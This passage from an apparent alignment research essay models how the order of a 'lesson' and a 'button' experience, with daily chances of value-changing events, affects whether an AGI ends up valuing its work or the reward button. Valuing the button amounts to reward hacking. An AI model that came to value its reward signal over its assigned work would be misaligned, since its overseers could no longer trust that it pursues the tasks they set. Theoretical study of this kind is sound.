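| Lesson, then button | 0.001% | 0.1% | 4% |

If an AGI has a 0.1% chance each day of having the experience that changes its values, order makes a large difference at the end of training but almost none ten years later. This is what one would expect from Byrnes's argument for continual learning, because nearly every AGI has had the experience by then. If the daily chance is 0.001%, most of the difference remains after ten years. To predict how long an order effect will last, an observer would therefore need to know how reliably the AGI can avoid experiences that would change its values.

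Even with all this information, an observer could not say what a particular AGI would value if it met the button before the lesson. At the end of training, 63% of such AGIs would value the button and 37% would value their work, depending only on whether an accident had happened. To tell which one an AGI valued, the observer would need a record of what it had done or a test of what it chose.
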